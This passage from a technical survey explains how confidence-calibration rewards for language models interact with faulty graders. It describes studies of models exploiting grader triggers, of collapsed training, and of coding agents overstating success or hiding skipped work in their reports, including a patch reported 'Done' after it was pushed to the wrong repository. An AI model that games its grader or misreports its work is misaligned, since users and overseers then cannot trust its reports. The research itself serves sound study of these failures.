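A correct answer now gets a reward of at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever the stated confidence. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both equal $\beta$, the best confidence is still $p$, and reporting it gives an expected reward of $p + \beta p^2$. The incentive to try hard questions is much stronger. With $\beta = 1$, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.13 to the expected reward, compared with 0.03 under RLCR. The two weights have to be equal for the best confidence to match the chance of being correct. If $\beta_1$ were twice $\beta_2$, the best confidence for an answer with a 50% chance would be 67%.

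With this reward, the smallest model's accuracy rose to 45.5%, slightly above that of correctness-only training, but its ECE was 0.30, compared with 0.09 under RLCR. RLCR's ECE is low partly because the model stopped attempting real answers, and a model that gives no useful answers and reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

The new agents' ECE and Brier score were also almost identical, as happens when a model reports only 0% or 100%. The agents probably learned to sort most answers into "sure" and "not sure". In that case, most of the 0.30 would come from wrong answers given with nearly full confidence.

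### One reward for two tasks

GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same advantage, so under RLCR a badly chosen confidence can also penalize the answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in all four attempts. It states 90% confidence in three of them, which earn 0.99 each, and 20% in the fourth, which earns 0.36. The average is 0.83, so the fourth attempt has an advantage of −0.47, and training makes its correct solution less likely along with its poor confidence estimate.

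Pavlenko and colleagues split each attempt into two blocks. The solution gets an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence report gets one based only on the Brier score. In the example, the four solutions would all have an advantage of zero, and only the "20%" would become less likely.

A wrong solution usually gets a worse Brier score than a correct one, even when the model has judged its chances well. Pavlenko and colleagues therefore compare each confidence report only with reports on other attempts that had the same outcome. This needs enough correct and incorrect attempts at the same question, which a model may not produce if the question is very easy or very hard.

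Separate credit gave results similar to RLCR's. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 75% accuracy with either method, with an ECE of 0.032 for separate credit and 0.043 for RLCR. Separate credit improved a 3-billion-parameter model's ECE more, from 0.059 to 0.030, but lowered its accuracy by about one point. On much harder competition problems, the larger model's ECE was worse with separate credit (0.126) than with RLCR (0.092). So mixed credit seems to be a modest problem for RLCR on mathematics.

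Crediting the solution and the confidence separately has a clearer advantage with the log score. When Pavlenko and colleagues combined the two into a single reward, the log score often led their model to refuse to answer. With separate credit, the confidence score doesn't affect the solution's reward, so a deliberately wrong answer has no benefit. The same model then reached 76.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03, although it needed twice as many training steps.

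### Confidence as a written number

RLCR also requires the model to write its confidence as text, and Fan and colleagues see two problems with this. A model chooses each word partly at random, so it may write 0.7 one time and 0.9 another after the same solution. The Brier penalty then includes the variance of these numbers as well as the error in their average. Training can remove this randomness by making the model always write the same number after a given solution, but in practice models use only a handful of numbers across all solutions. On mathematics, a user of RLCR's reports had just 15 possible thresholds for deciding which answers to accept.

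The second drawback is that the reward shows only how good a written number was, not which way or how far to move it. If the model writes 0.9 and the answer is wrong, it gets a low reward and has to learn by trial and error that 0.6 would have been better.

Fan and colleagues' alternative, called CREDO, reserves two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens. It can take any value between 0 and 1 and is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so training can adjust it directly to reduce the squared error. The target for each attempt's confidence is halfway between that attempt's outcome and the average success rate of all eight attempts at the question. This makes the target less noisy but pulls the confidence estimates for different attempts at the same question closer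 together.

In one training run on mathematics with Qwen3-8B, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 68.2% and 0.167 for RLCR. It also gave 372 possible thresholds. The two tokens and the direct adjustment both seem to matter. ECE rose to 0.262 when Fan and colleagues kept the tokens but trained them only through the reward, and to 0.251 when they kept the direct adjustment but took the confidence from the probabilities of written digits.

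A simpler method, adding a small separate predictor to an ordinary RLVR model, came close to CREDO's calibration, with an ECE of 0.106 on mathematics. Like Damani and colleagues' classifier, it provides much of the improvement in calibration without changing how the model learns to answer. CREDO had a clearer advantage in accuracy, partly because it gives more weight to attempts whose outcome differs from the model's confidence.

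### Programs and agents

Fan and colleagues also used RLCR to train models on 9,500 programming problems from the DeepCoder collection, then evaluated the models on other programming problems. They graded the answers to both sets by running tests.

| Method (average of three runs) | Share that passed | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | **58.1%** | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| RLCR | 55.3% | **0.82** | **0.08** |

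The Brier penalty therefore works with unit tests much as it does with answer keys, with some loss of accuracy. Calibration varied a lot between the three RLVR runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a single run, CREDO did better than both, with 61.4% passing and an ECE of 0.05. All of these figures measure calibration against the test results.

Calibration learned in one subject carried over only partly to another. An RLCR model trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.23 on programming problems, better than RLVR's 0.32 but about three times the ECE of the RLCR model trained on programming.

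These were self-contained exercises with a single program as the answer. Xuan and colleagues trained agents that use tools over several turns, which is closer to longer work. Besides the search agents, they trained one that solves mathematics problems by writing and running code. The margin-separated reward lowered its ECE on MATH-500 from 0.15 to 0.06. On two sets of much harder competition problems, ECE fell from about 0.69 to 0.57 on one and 0.52 on the other, so the agent remained badly overconfident.

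The kind of tool also affected confidence before any calibration training. On one question set, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 95% for an agent trained to search the web. On MATH-500, it fell from 97% without tools to 89% for an agent trained to run code. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because running code produces visible errors, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

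Neither study covers the tasks where self-assessment would be most useful, such as changes to a large software project that take an agent hours. Xuan and colleagues point out that they tested only short answers and mathematics, where correctness is well defined, and that feedback on longer tasks may come later and be less clear.

### The method in late 2026

Newer studies use RLCR as a standard baseline. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (October 2026) trained three models on mathematics problems with RLVR, RLCR and their own variant. The table gives accuracy on mathematics and ECE on other kinds of question.

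| Model | Accuracy: RLVR | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: RL-ARC | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR | ECE: RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | **56.9%** | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.50 | 0.20 | **0.16** |
| Qwen3-8B | **66.6%** | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.48 | 0.22 | **0.17** |
| Llama-8B | **59.5%** | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.53 | 0.28 | **0.19** |

RLCR again greatly improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, but it lowered accuracy by anywhere from less than one point to more than seven. Damani and colleagues' finding that RLCR hardly reduces accuracy therefore doesn't hold for every model.

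RL-ARC has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is correct, the reward penalizes any difference between the two numbers. When the answer is wrong, it penalizes confidence in the reasoning. With both penalties, the model earns the most reward on average by stating a confidence in the answer below the true chance that it is correct. This is because low confidence in the reasoning reduces the penalty for wrong answers, and the penalty on differences then pulls down confidence in the answer. This downward shift could have improved calibration because the models were overconfident, but it doesn't explain all of the improvement. The penalty for wrong answers alone doesn't change the best confidence in the answer, yet it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.20 to 0.15.

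Developers can penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence while keeping the reward proper. RLCR penalizes both equally. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with stating 70%. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives $q$ for a correct answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Stating 70% still maximizes the expected reward, but stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. Such a reward could suit a user who accepts confident work without checking it. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards of this kind generally produced less overconfident models.

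Better answers always increase this reward too, yet on DeepMath the model's accuracy on easy problems was 33%, compared with 53% for correctness-only training. The incentive to attempt hard problems may have been too weak, since an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success receives an average reward of only 0.005. As with the search agents, proving that a reward has the right optimum does not guarantee that training will reach it.

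The proofs also assume that verdicts are correct, and Tan and colleagues list grading errors among their limitations. Damani and colleagues found that such errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. Most programming tasks don't have a check that accurate.

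## What a model learns when the grader errs

RLCR gives a model the highest expected reward for stating its true chance of success, but success means passing the grader. The model learns to estimate its chance of passing, which can be far from its chance of being correct when some verdicts are wrong.

### Confidence under wrong verdicts

Let $a$ be the grader's false-positive rate and $b$ its false-negative rate. An answer with a chance $p$ of being correct can pass in two ways. It can be correct and accepted, with probability $p(1-b)$, or wrong and accepted anyway, with probability $(1-p)a$. Its chance of passing is therefore

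$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p .$$

In training, the RLCR reward uses the grader's verdict in place of correctness. Its expected value is therefore $s^2-(q-s)^2$, which is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $s$.

Suppose a test suite accepts 30% of wrong patches and rejects 5% of correct ones, so that $q = 0.30 + 0.65p$.

| Chance of being correct | Best confidence to state | Difference |
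|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 points |
| 40% | 56% | +16 points |
| 85.7% | 85.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 88.5% | −1.5 points |
| 100% | 95% | −5 points |

An agent that honestly reports 40% for a patch with a 40% chance of being correct scores 0.288 on average, while reporting 56% scores 0.314, so training moves it away from the honest number. The honest report and the highest-scoring report agree only at $p = a/(a+b)$, here 85.7%. The agent learns to be slightly underconfident above that point and increasingly overconfident below it. The error is largest for the patches most likely to be wrong, which are the ones a user most needs a warning about.

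Comparing average confidence with average accuracy may not reveal this. An agent's average overconfidence equals the share of all its attempts that the grader wrongly accepts minus the share that the grader wrongly rejects. If 85.7% of the patches are correct, these shares are equal, so average confidence matches average accuracy even if most individual forecasts are inaccurate.

When the two error rates are equal, confidence moves towards 50% but the ranking of answers stays the same, as with flaky tests. If the grader reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, an answer with a 95% chance of being correct should get 77% confidence, and one with a 5% chance should get 23%. A user who checks the least confident answers first would still check the same ones. But a user who accepts everything above 90% would accept nothing, since even an answer that is certain to be correct gets only 80%.

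The ranking stays correct only if the error rates are the same for all kinds of work. Suppose the tests for date parsing accept 5% of wrong patches, the tests for exporting tables accept 60%, and both reject 5% of correct ones. The model would then learn to give 68% confidence to a parsing patch with a 70% chance of being correct, and 77.5% to an export patch with a 50% chance. A user who checks the patch with the lower confidence first would start with the better one.

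In the extreme case, a wrong answer is certain to pass. A model that gives this answer with 100% confidence earns the full reward of 1, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of passing earns 0.49 on average. Under a plain pass/fail reward, the two answers would earn 1 and 0.70 on average, so adding the Brier penalty increases the wrong answer's advantage.

The theorem of Damani and colleagues still holds, because it applies to whatever outcome the grader supplies. In their HotpotQA training, the grader required an exact string match with the answer key, so "the US" would fail if the key had "United States". Suppose string matching rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model that was certain of an answer should then report 90%, and an ECE measured with the same string matching would still be zero.

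### Random errors and learning to solve tasks

Ordinary RLVR makes answers more likely when they score above their group's average. With wrong verdicts, a correct answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is

$$J = 1-a-b,$$

known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. For the test suite that accepts 30% of wrong patches and rejects 5% of correct ones, it is 0.65.

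*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what this means for GRPO. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$. If $J$ is positive, training moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, and if it is negative, training does the reverse. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic movement. In this theory, random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, so training with a grader whose $J$ is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

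Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and reversing verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
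| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed near $J = 0$, as predicted, and the model learned something even from a grader that rejected 70% of correct answers. False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, when accuracy at lower values of $J$ was still well below that of the clean run. The experiment therefore supports the claim about learning speed much better than the claim that all graders with positive $J$ lead to the same final accuracy.

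That claim also depends on the training method and the model. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and in Rad and colleagues' own analysis, this penalty makes final accuracy depend on $J$ however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with the verdicts reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

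### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied how grader errors are distributed as well as how common they are. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming exercises from MBPP, each with three tests, and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a group of attempts at the same exercise.

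Without grader errors, the model scored 0.890 on 90 other exercises. Its average score stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, and fell by about two points with 30%. At 40% and above, it dropped substantially. These differences are uncertain because each setting had only three to six runs. The 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

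Reversing all the results in a group flips the sign of every advantage, so the training step is the same size but points the opposite way. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average step is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ times as large as without errors but points in the same direction, which is why the model can tolerate so many errors.

Reversing the results of individual attempts does more harm than reversing whole groups because it scrambles the comparison within a group. With an error rate of 10%, the final score was 0.883 when Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups, 0.863 when they reversed individual attempts, and 0.852 when they reversed individual test results. The score at the same point without added errors was 0.884. Some of these settings had only two runs, but the results suggest that $J$ alone doesn't determine how much a model learns.

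Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 when it was trained on the real tests. With the smaller judge, the rewards kept rising while the model's real score fell. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in more than their error rates.

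The study's title therefore applies mainly to errors that Plesner and colleagues drew again each time the model returned to an exercise, which cancel out over many attempts. A real test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time, and the study did not simulate such persistent errors.

### Errors that a model can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random grading errors with systematic ones, which depend on the question or on something in the answer. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always determine the right answer, and built specific errors into the grader. One grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", another accepted any containing "python", and a third accepted answers within 10% of the correct one.

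| Grader | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
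| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did much less damage than one that accepted every answer containing a particular word, such as "Certainly". A model can learn to write that word, but it can't learn which wrong answers will be accepted at random. False positives that a model can learn to trigger are called exploitable.

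The words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of what else the model wrote with them. With "Certainly", the model opened its response with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once nearly every response passed, the rewards differed too little for the model to learn much from them, and accuracy stopped improving. With "python", the model began writing Python-like code and making up the number that the code would print. Training rewarded these made-up answers, and the model lost the ability to do the sums.

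Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage, which is how well the responses containing a trigger would have scored, relative to their groups, with a correct grader. They used 51 three-word phrases as triggers in separate training runs. The phrase "to the result" was in 12.1% of the initial responses, mostly good ones, and accuracy with this trigger levelled off at 68%. The phrase "reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but appeared in worse responses. With that trigger, the model learned to repeat its instructions over and over without answering, and accuracy fell to 2%.

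A grader's initial error rate can therefore be a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. In another comparison, Egashira and colleagues took a grader that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one and changed it to accept errors on only one side. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the trained models did worse, apparently because the one-sided reward pushed them towards answers that were too high or too low.

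Systematic false negatives were much less harmful because a model can avoid them by changing how it presents a correct answer. When the grader rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. OLMo filled its responses with repetitive English words, which the language detector misidentified.

Using a correct grader for some of the training steps helped, but how many steps it took depended on the error. Where accuracy had only levelled off, using the correct grader in one step out of ten mostly restored normal learning. With the "python" trigger, accuracy still collapsed at that rate, though a little more slowly, and preventing the collapse took a correct grader every second step. Even then, the models usually kept writing the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which passed both graders.

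Whether a model finds a trigger depends on what it already tends to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" in training, so the same flaw in the grader had no effect on it. Egashira and colleagues chose simple tasks and obvious triggers, so their results are clear but may exaggerate how easily models exploit an ordinary test suite.

Models sometimes find such errors in graders that nobody has sabotaged. In one study that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, a judging model tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the outputs from a model trained against it were just "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

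### Weak tests in ordinary use

Existing test suites also make systematic errors, but not all of these are exploitable. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP exercises in two ways that differed only in the tests used for grading. One used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per exercise. Zhang repeated each five times.

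The version trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward in training. On exercises that neither version had seen, graded with the extra tests, it scored only 0.20 points lower. Zhang had decided before the experiment that a loss below 1.5 points was acceptable, and the upper confidence bound on the loss was 0.75. So the weak tests inflated the training score considerably but had little effect on what the model could do.

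In this MBPP study, the amount of accepted wrong code did not grow during training. The wrong programs shared no trick that the model could reuse across exercises. On the exercise that produced the most of them, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. When a correct and a wrong program in the same group both passed, they earned the same reward, so training did not favor the wrong one.

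These results come from small models trained for 400 steps on short exercises. A larger model trained for longer might find something to exploit. Failing the extra tests did not prove that a program was wrong. Zhang confirmed errors in 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them.

For self-assessment, the important result is that the grader's errors were concentrated in certain exercises. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise and flagged the 77 exercises where the original tests accepted at least one solution that the extra tests rejected. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs for these exercises failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% for the other 173. Even if only half of the failing programs were really wrong, they would make up nearly a quarter of the rewarded programs in the first group and about 1% in the second.

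A model that had learned to predict the original tests perfectly would be equally confident in both groups. Its confidence would be poorly calibrated, and it would also no longer separate the programs that need checking from those that don't.

A model might avoid this if it could recognize the errors by some other means. In an exploratory follow-up, Zhang tested whether two frontier models could recognize their own wrong programs that had passed the tests. They did so only weakly, and even the best result was far below that of the same kind of check on a weaker model's errors. Two models and one set of exercises are weak evidence about frontier models in general, but the results give no reason to expect that models will easily correct for a weak grader on their own.

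### What verdicts alone cannot distinguish

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a longer training record would not solve the problem. Suppose a model makes the same 100 attempts in two situations, and the grader accepts the same 80 answers in each, but all 80 are correct in the first situation and only 50 in the second. The training record, including every question, answer, verdict and change to the model, is the same in both, so no method that uses only this record can tell them apart.

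Moya and colleagues derive three results from this, for a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones:

- Nobody can tell from the record whether the grader has accepted any wrong answers.
- Even someone who knows that it has cannot reliably tell which ones they are.
- No adjustment to training based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct answers.

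The same argument applies to stated confidence. Training on identical records produces identical models, so a model that learned to output "80%" in one situation would also output it in the other, where only half of its answers are correct.

The proof treats every pattern of correctness that fits the verdicts as possible. In practice, a person or model that can do some arithmetic can rule out many of these patterns by reading the answers. Similarly, a model might well recognize that its program only looks up the expected outputs. But if the program always passes, a Brier reward on the verdicts gives $1-0.8^2 = 0.36$ for reporting 20% confidence and 1 for reporting 100%. The reward would therefore train the model to ignore such evidence when reporting its confidence.

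Moya and colleagues also show how badly training can go when $J$ is positive. They had a small language model replace the digits in a sequence according to a rule, and the grader checked only the last two digits. Each question included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that would pass and 40% wrong answers that would fail. If the model's own answers had the same proportions, the grader accepted 30 of every 70 wrong answers, which gives $J = 0.57$.

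After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. By then the grader accepted almost every wrong answer the model gave, so $J$ had fallen nearly to zero. $J$ was never negative, because the grader rejected no correct answers. The theory that positive $J$ leads to correct answers assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but here some kinds always passed, and training could favor them.

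The result also depended on how many of the initially accepted answers were wrong. In a simpler simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% were wrong, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%. Verifier reward increased in all three cases, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the declines in correctness.

Information from outside the grader can help correct for its errors. When Moya and colleagues checked a quarter of the digit answers the grader had accepted for correctness and used the results to adjust training, 95.2% of the model's answers to new questions were correct.

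### Solving tasks and judging them

The training experiments in this section measured accuracy, not stated confidence. Their results and the formula for $q$ suggest, but do not directly show, that grader noise can damage a model's ability to judge its own answers even when the noise hardly affects how well the model solves tasks.

To learn which answers are better, a model needs only the differences between rewards in a group. The constant $a$ in the expected verdict $a + Jp$ disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average, and a positive $J$ mostly changes the speed of learning. But learning how confident to be depends on the actual level of the expected verdict, and the Brier reward doesn't remove $a$ or $J$ from it.

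Two of Egashira and colleagues' runs with Qwen show how large the effect could be. The model ended with 82.2% accuracy on the sums when the grader accepted half of the wrong answers at random, and 84.1% when it rejected half of the correct answers at random. If the two models had also learned to state the confidence that a Brier reward favours, the first would have stated 91% on average and the second 42%, despite their similar accuracy.

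Occasional correct grading might repair a model's accuracy but not its confidence. Suppose a flawed grader accepts everything the model writes, and a correct grader replaces it in one step out of ten. If the model cannot tell which grader it will face, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct has a $0.9 + 0.1p$ chance of passing. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct should then get 95% confidence, and one with a 90% chance should get 99%. This much correct grading restored most of the lost accuracy for the "Certainly" trigger, but the model's confidence would be almost useless to readers.

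Some direct evidence comes from image classifiers, which are simpler than language models but face a similar problem. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, studied classifiers for images that included medical ones, where some labels are wrong because physicians may disagree about the diagnosis. Developers often calibrate such a network after training by adjusting its confidence to fit a separate set of labelled images. Penso found that wrong labels disrupted these calibration methods more than they disrupted the network's training.

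The formula suggests why. Suppose a network must choose between two diagnoses, and 20% of the labels are reversed at random. An image with a 90% chance of showing a benign growth will have the label "benign" 74% of the time. "Benign" is still the better answer, so the classification doesn't change, but a network calibrated on those labels will report 74% confidence. A language model trained on verdicts may not behave exactly the same way, because its answers and its confidence change together.

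Researchers could check this inference more closely with Zhang's two sets of tests. They could train one model with RLCR on the original tests and another on the extra tests, then compare each model's confidence with carefully checked results. If the inference is right, the two models should solve about the same number of new exercises, but the one trained on the original tests should be more confident in wrong programs that those tests would accept. Equal confidence in such programs would suggest that models rely on knowledge from earlier training more than the formula assumes.

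Even if the inference is right, a somewhat inaccurate grader can still be worth using. If its errors are random, the best confidence differs from the true chance of being correct by at most the larger of its two error rates. A grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones would shift confidence by at most 5 percentage points. That is far less than the miscalibration of Damani and colleagues' ordinary RLVR model, so training confidence on such verdicts could still be a large improvement.

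That limit does not apply once a model has found an exploitable error. If Qwen had opened every response with "Certainly", every response would have passed, and a Brier reward would have favoured 100% confidence in all of them, although only 64.3% were correct. The reward would also have favoured 100% confidence if every response had opened with "python", although only 0.6% were correct.

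## How unreliable grading can teach false claims of success

Users usually decide whether to check a model's work based on a written report, such as "Fixed the bug, all tests pass", rather than a stated probability. If flawed verdicts can teach a model to state too much confidence, they might also teach it to write reports that make unfinished work sound finished.

Researchers have measured three things: the confidence agents state, whether agents did the work they say they did, and whether the claims in their everyday reports match the record. The results don't give a single rate of dishonesty, because an agent can accurately describe everything it did and still be far too sure that its patch works.

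### Confidence in finished patches

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, three models each attempted 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks. A fresh copy of the same model then read each patch and the changed project, and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. Other copies made estimates partway through the work, from the record up to that point.

| Model | Patches that passed | Average estimate, three quarters of the way through | Average estimate, finished patch | AUROC, finished patch | AUROC, when told to look for bugs |
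|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were overconfident about finished patches and barely better than chance at telling good ones from bad ones. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of this overconfidence, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. But even if every broken task had rejected a correct patch, the true success rates would be at most 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the models' estimates. In that case, Claude's overconfidence would shrink from 34 points to 4, so the degree of overconfidence is uncertain.

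Fresh copies of the models made the estimates, so they had no earlier claim of success to defend. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than another model's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident whether they were rating their own patches or another model's.

A finished patch seems to raise confidence just because it looks plausible. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success was 17% three quarters of the way through, below its true success rate, and 61% for finished patches. The copies that judged finished patches did not see the record of the agent's work, which may explain the jump. In one task, a copy estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began, because the agent might not find the exact name of a browser setting. Another copy gave 82% after seeing a plausible patch that in fact failed.

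The researchers also told the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for patches that passed and 12 points for patches that failed, so the prompt did not help it distinguish passing patches from failing ones. A simple statistical rescaling of GPT's original estimates lowered its ECE to 0.01. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for failing patches, which would be a real improvement, but with only 100 tasks it could be chance.

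None of this shows that a model was hiding anything, because a model that can't tell good patches from bad ones and expects most to work would give much the same estimates.

### Claims about work that never happened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures overclaiming, which does not depend on whether an agent's work is correct. An agent overclaims if it reports work that its own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. In the paper's test suite, OverclaimBench, agents must review a set of files and report what they covered. The tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs.

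Twelve models produced 1,140 reviews. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, 67.9% of the reviews were incomplete. Of those, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either falsely claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Falsely claimed a complete review |
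|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok's reports rarely contained false claims, but they usually did not disclose that the review was incomplete. A benchmark that counted only false statements would not have detected these omissions.

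Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 77%, but their users at least knew that it was incomplete.

In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to hand part of the work to subagents, copies of the model that work on a piece of the task and report back. More reviews then covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones, depending on the model, still failed to disclose the gap. Some main agents may not have known what their subagents had skipped, so this result is harder to interpret than the main one.

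These rates do not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also used a language model to classify the reports. But all the jobs were possible, and nothing in the instructions encouraged the agents to exaggerate.

### Reports in everyday use

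In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports, one per session, from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared the claims in each report with the agent's record up to that point. In 162 reports (37.24%), the record contradicted or did not support at least one claim, and 100 of these reports contained two or more such claims.

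In a separate analysis of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, about 69% overstated the success of the work. The rest included wrong counts, results credited to the wrong version of a program, and guesses about the cause of a bug, presented as fact.

Most of the examples involve real work. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the program that would use it, and told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". A grader that checked only the tests would have marked that task as successful.

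The developers in SWE-chat had chosen to publish their logs, so the 37% describes this sample, not coding agents in general. It also can't be compared directly with the 80% from OverclaimBench, which leaves out every completed review. Users had to notice a problem before they could challenge a claim, so visible failures, such as a plugin that hangs, probably look more common than they are.

The errors are in the same direction on all three measures. Agents also almost always reported success in Ivanov and colleagues' business tasks. But an agent could make this kind of error because it misjudged its work, lost track of what it had done, or learned that reporting success is rewarded.

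### The argument from weak grading

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues for the last of these explanations in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He bases his argument mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

In one case, Greenblatt asked an agent to convert a program so that it could do other work while waiting for slow operations. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the agent presented the leftover old code as a way to keep the program compatible with earlier versions. When he asked if it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

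Greenblatt calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the agent tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He expects that the main cause is poor grading of training tasks that are hard to check, but he presents this as a guess. The argument has five steps:

1. Some training tasks have no accurate automatic check.
2. On these tasks, graders accept some unfinished work because it looks finished.
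3. A confident report makes acceptance more likely, or at least tends to accompany it.
4. Training therefore makes such reports more common.
5. The model goes on writing them when it works for users.

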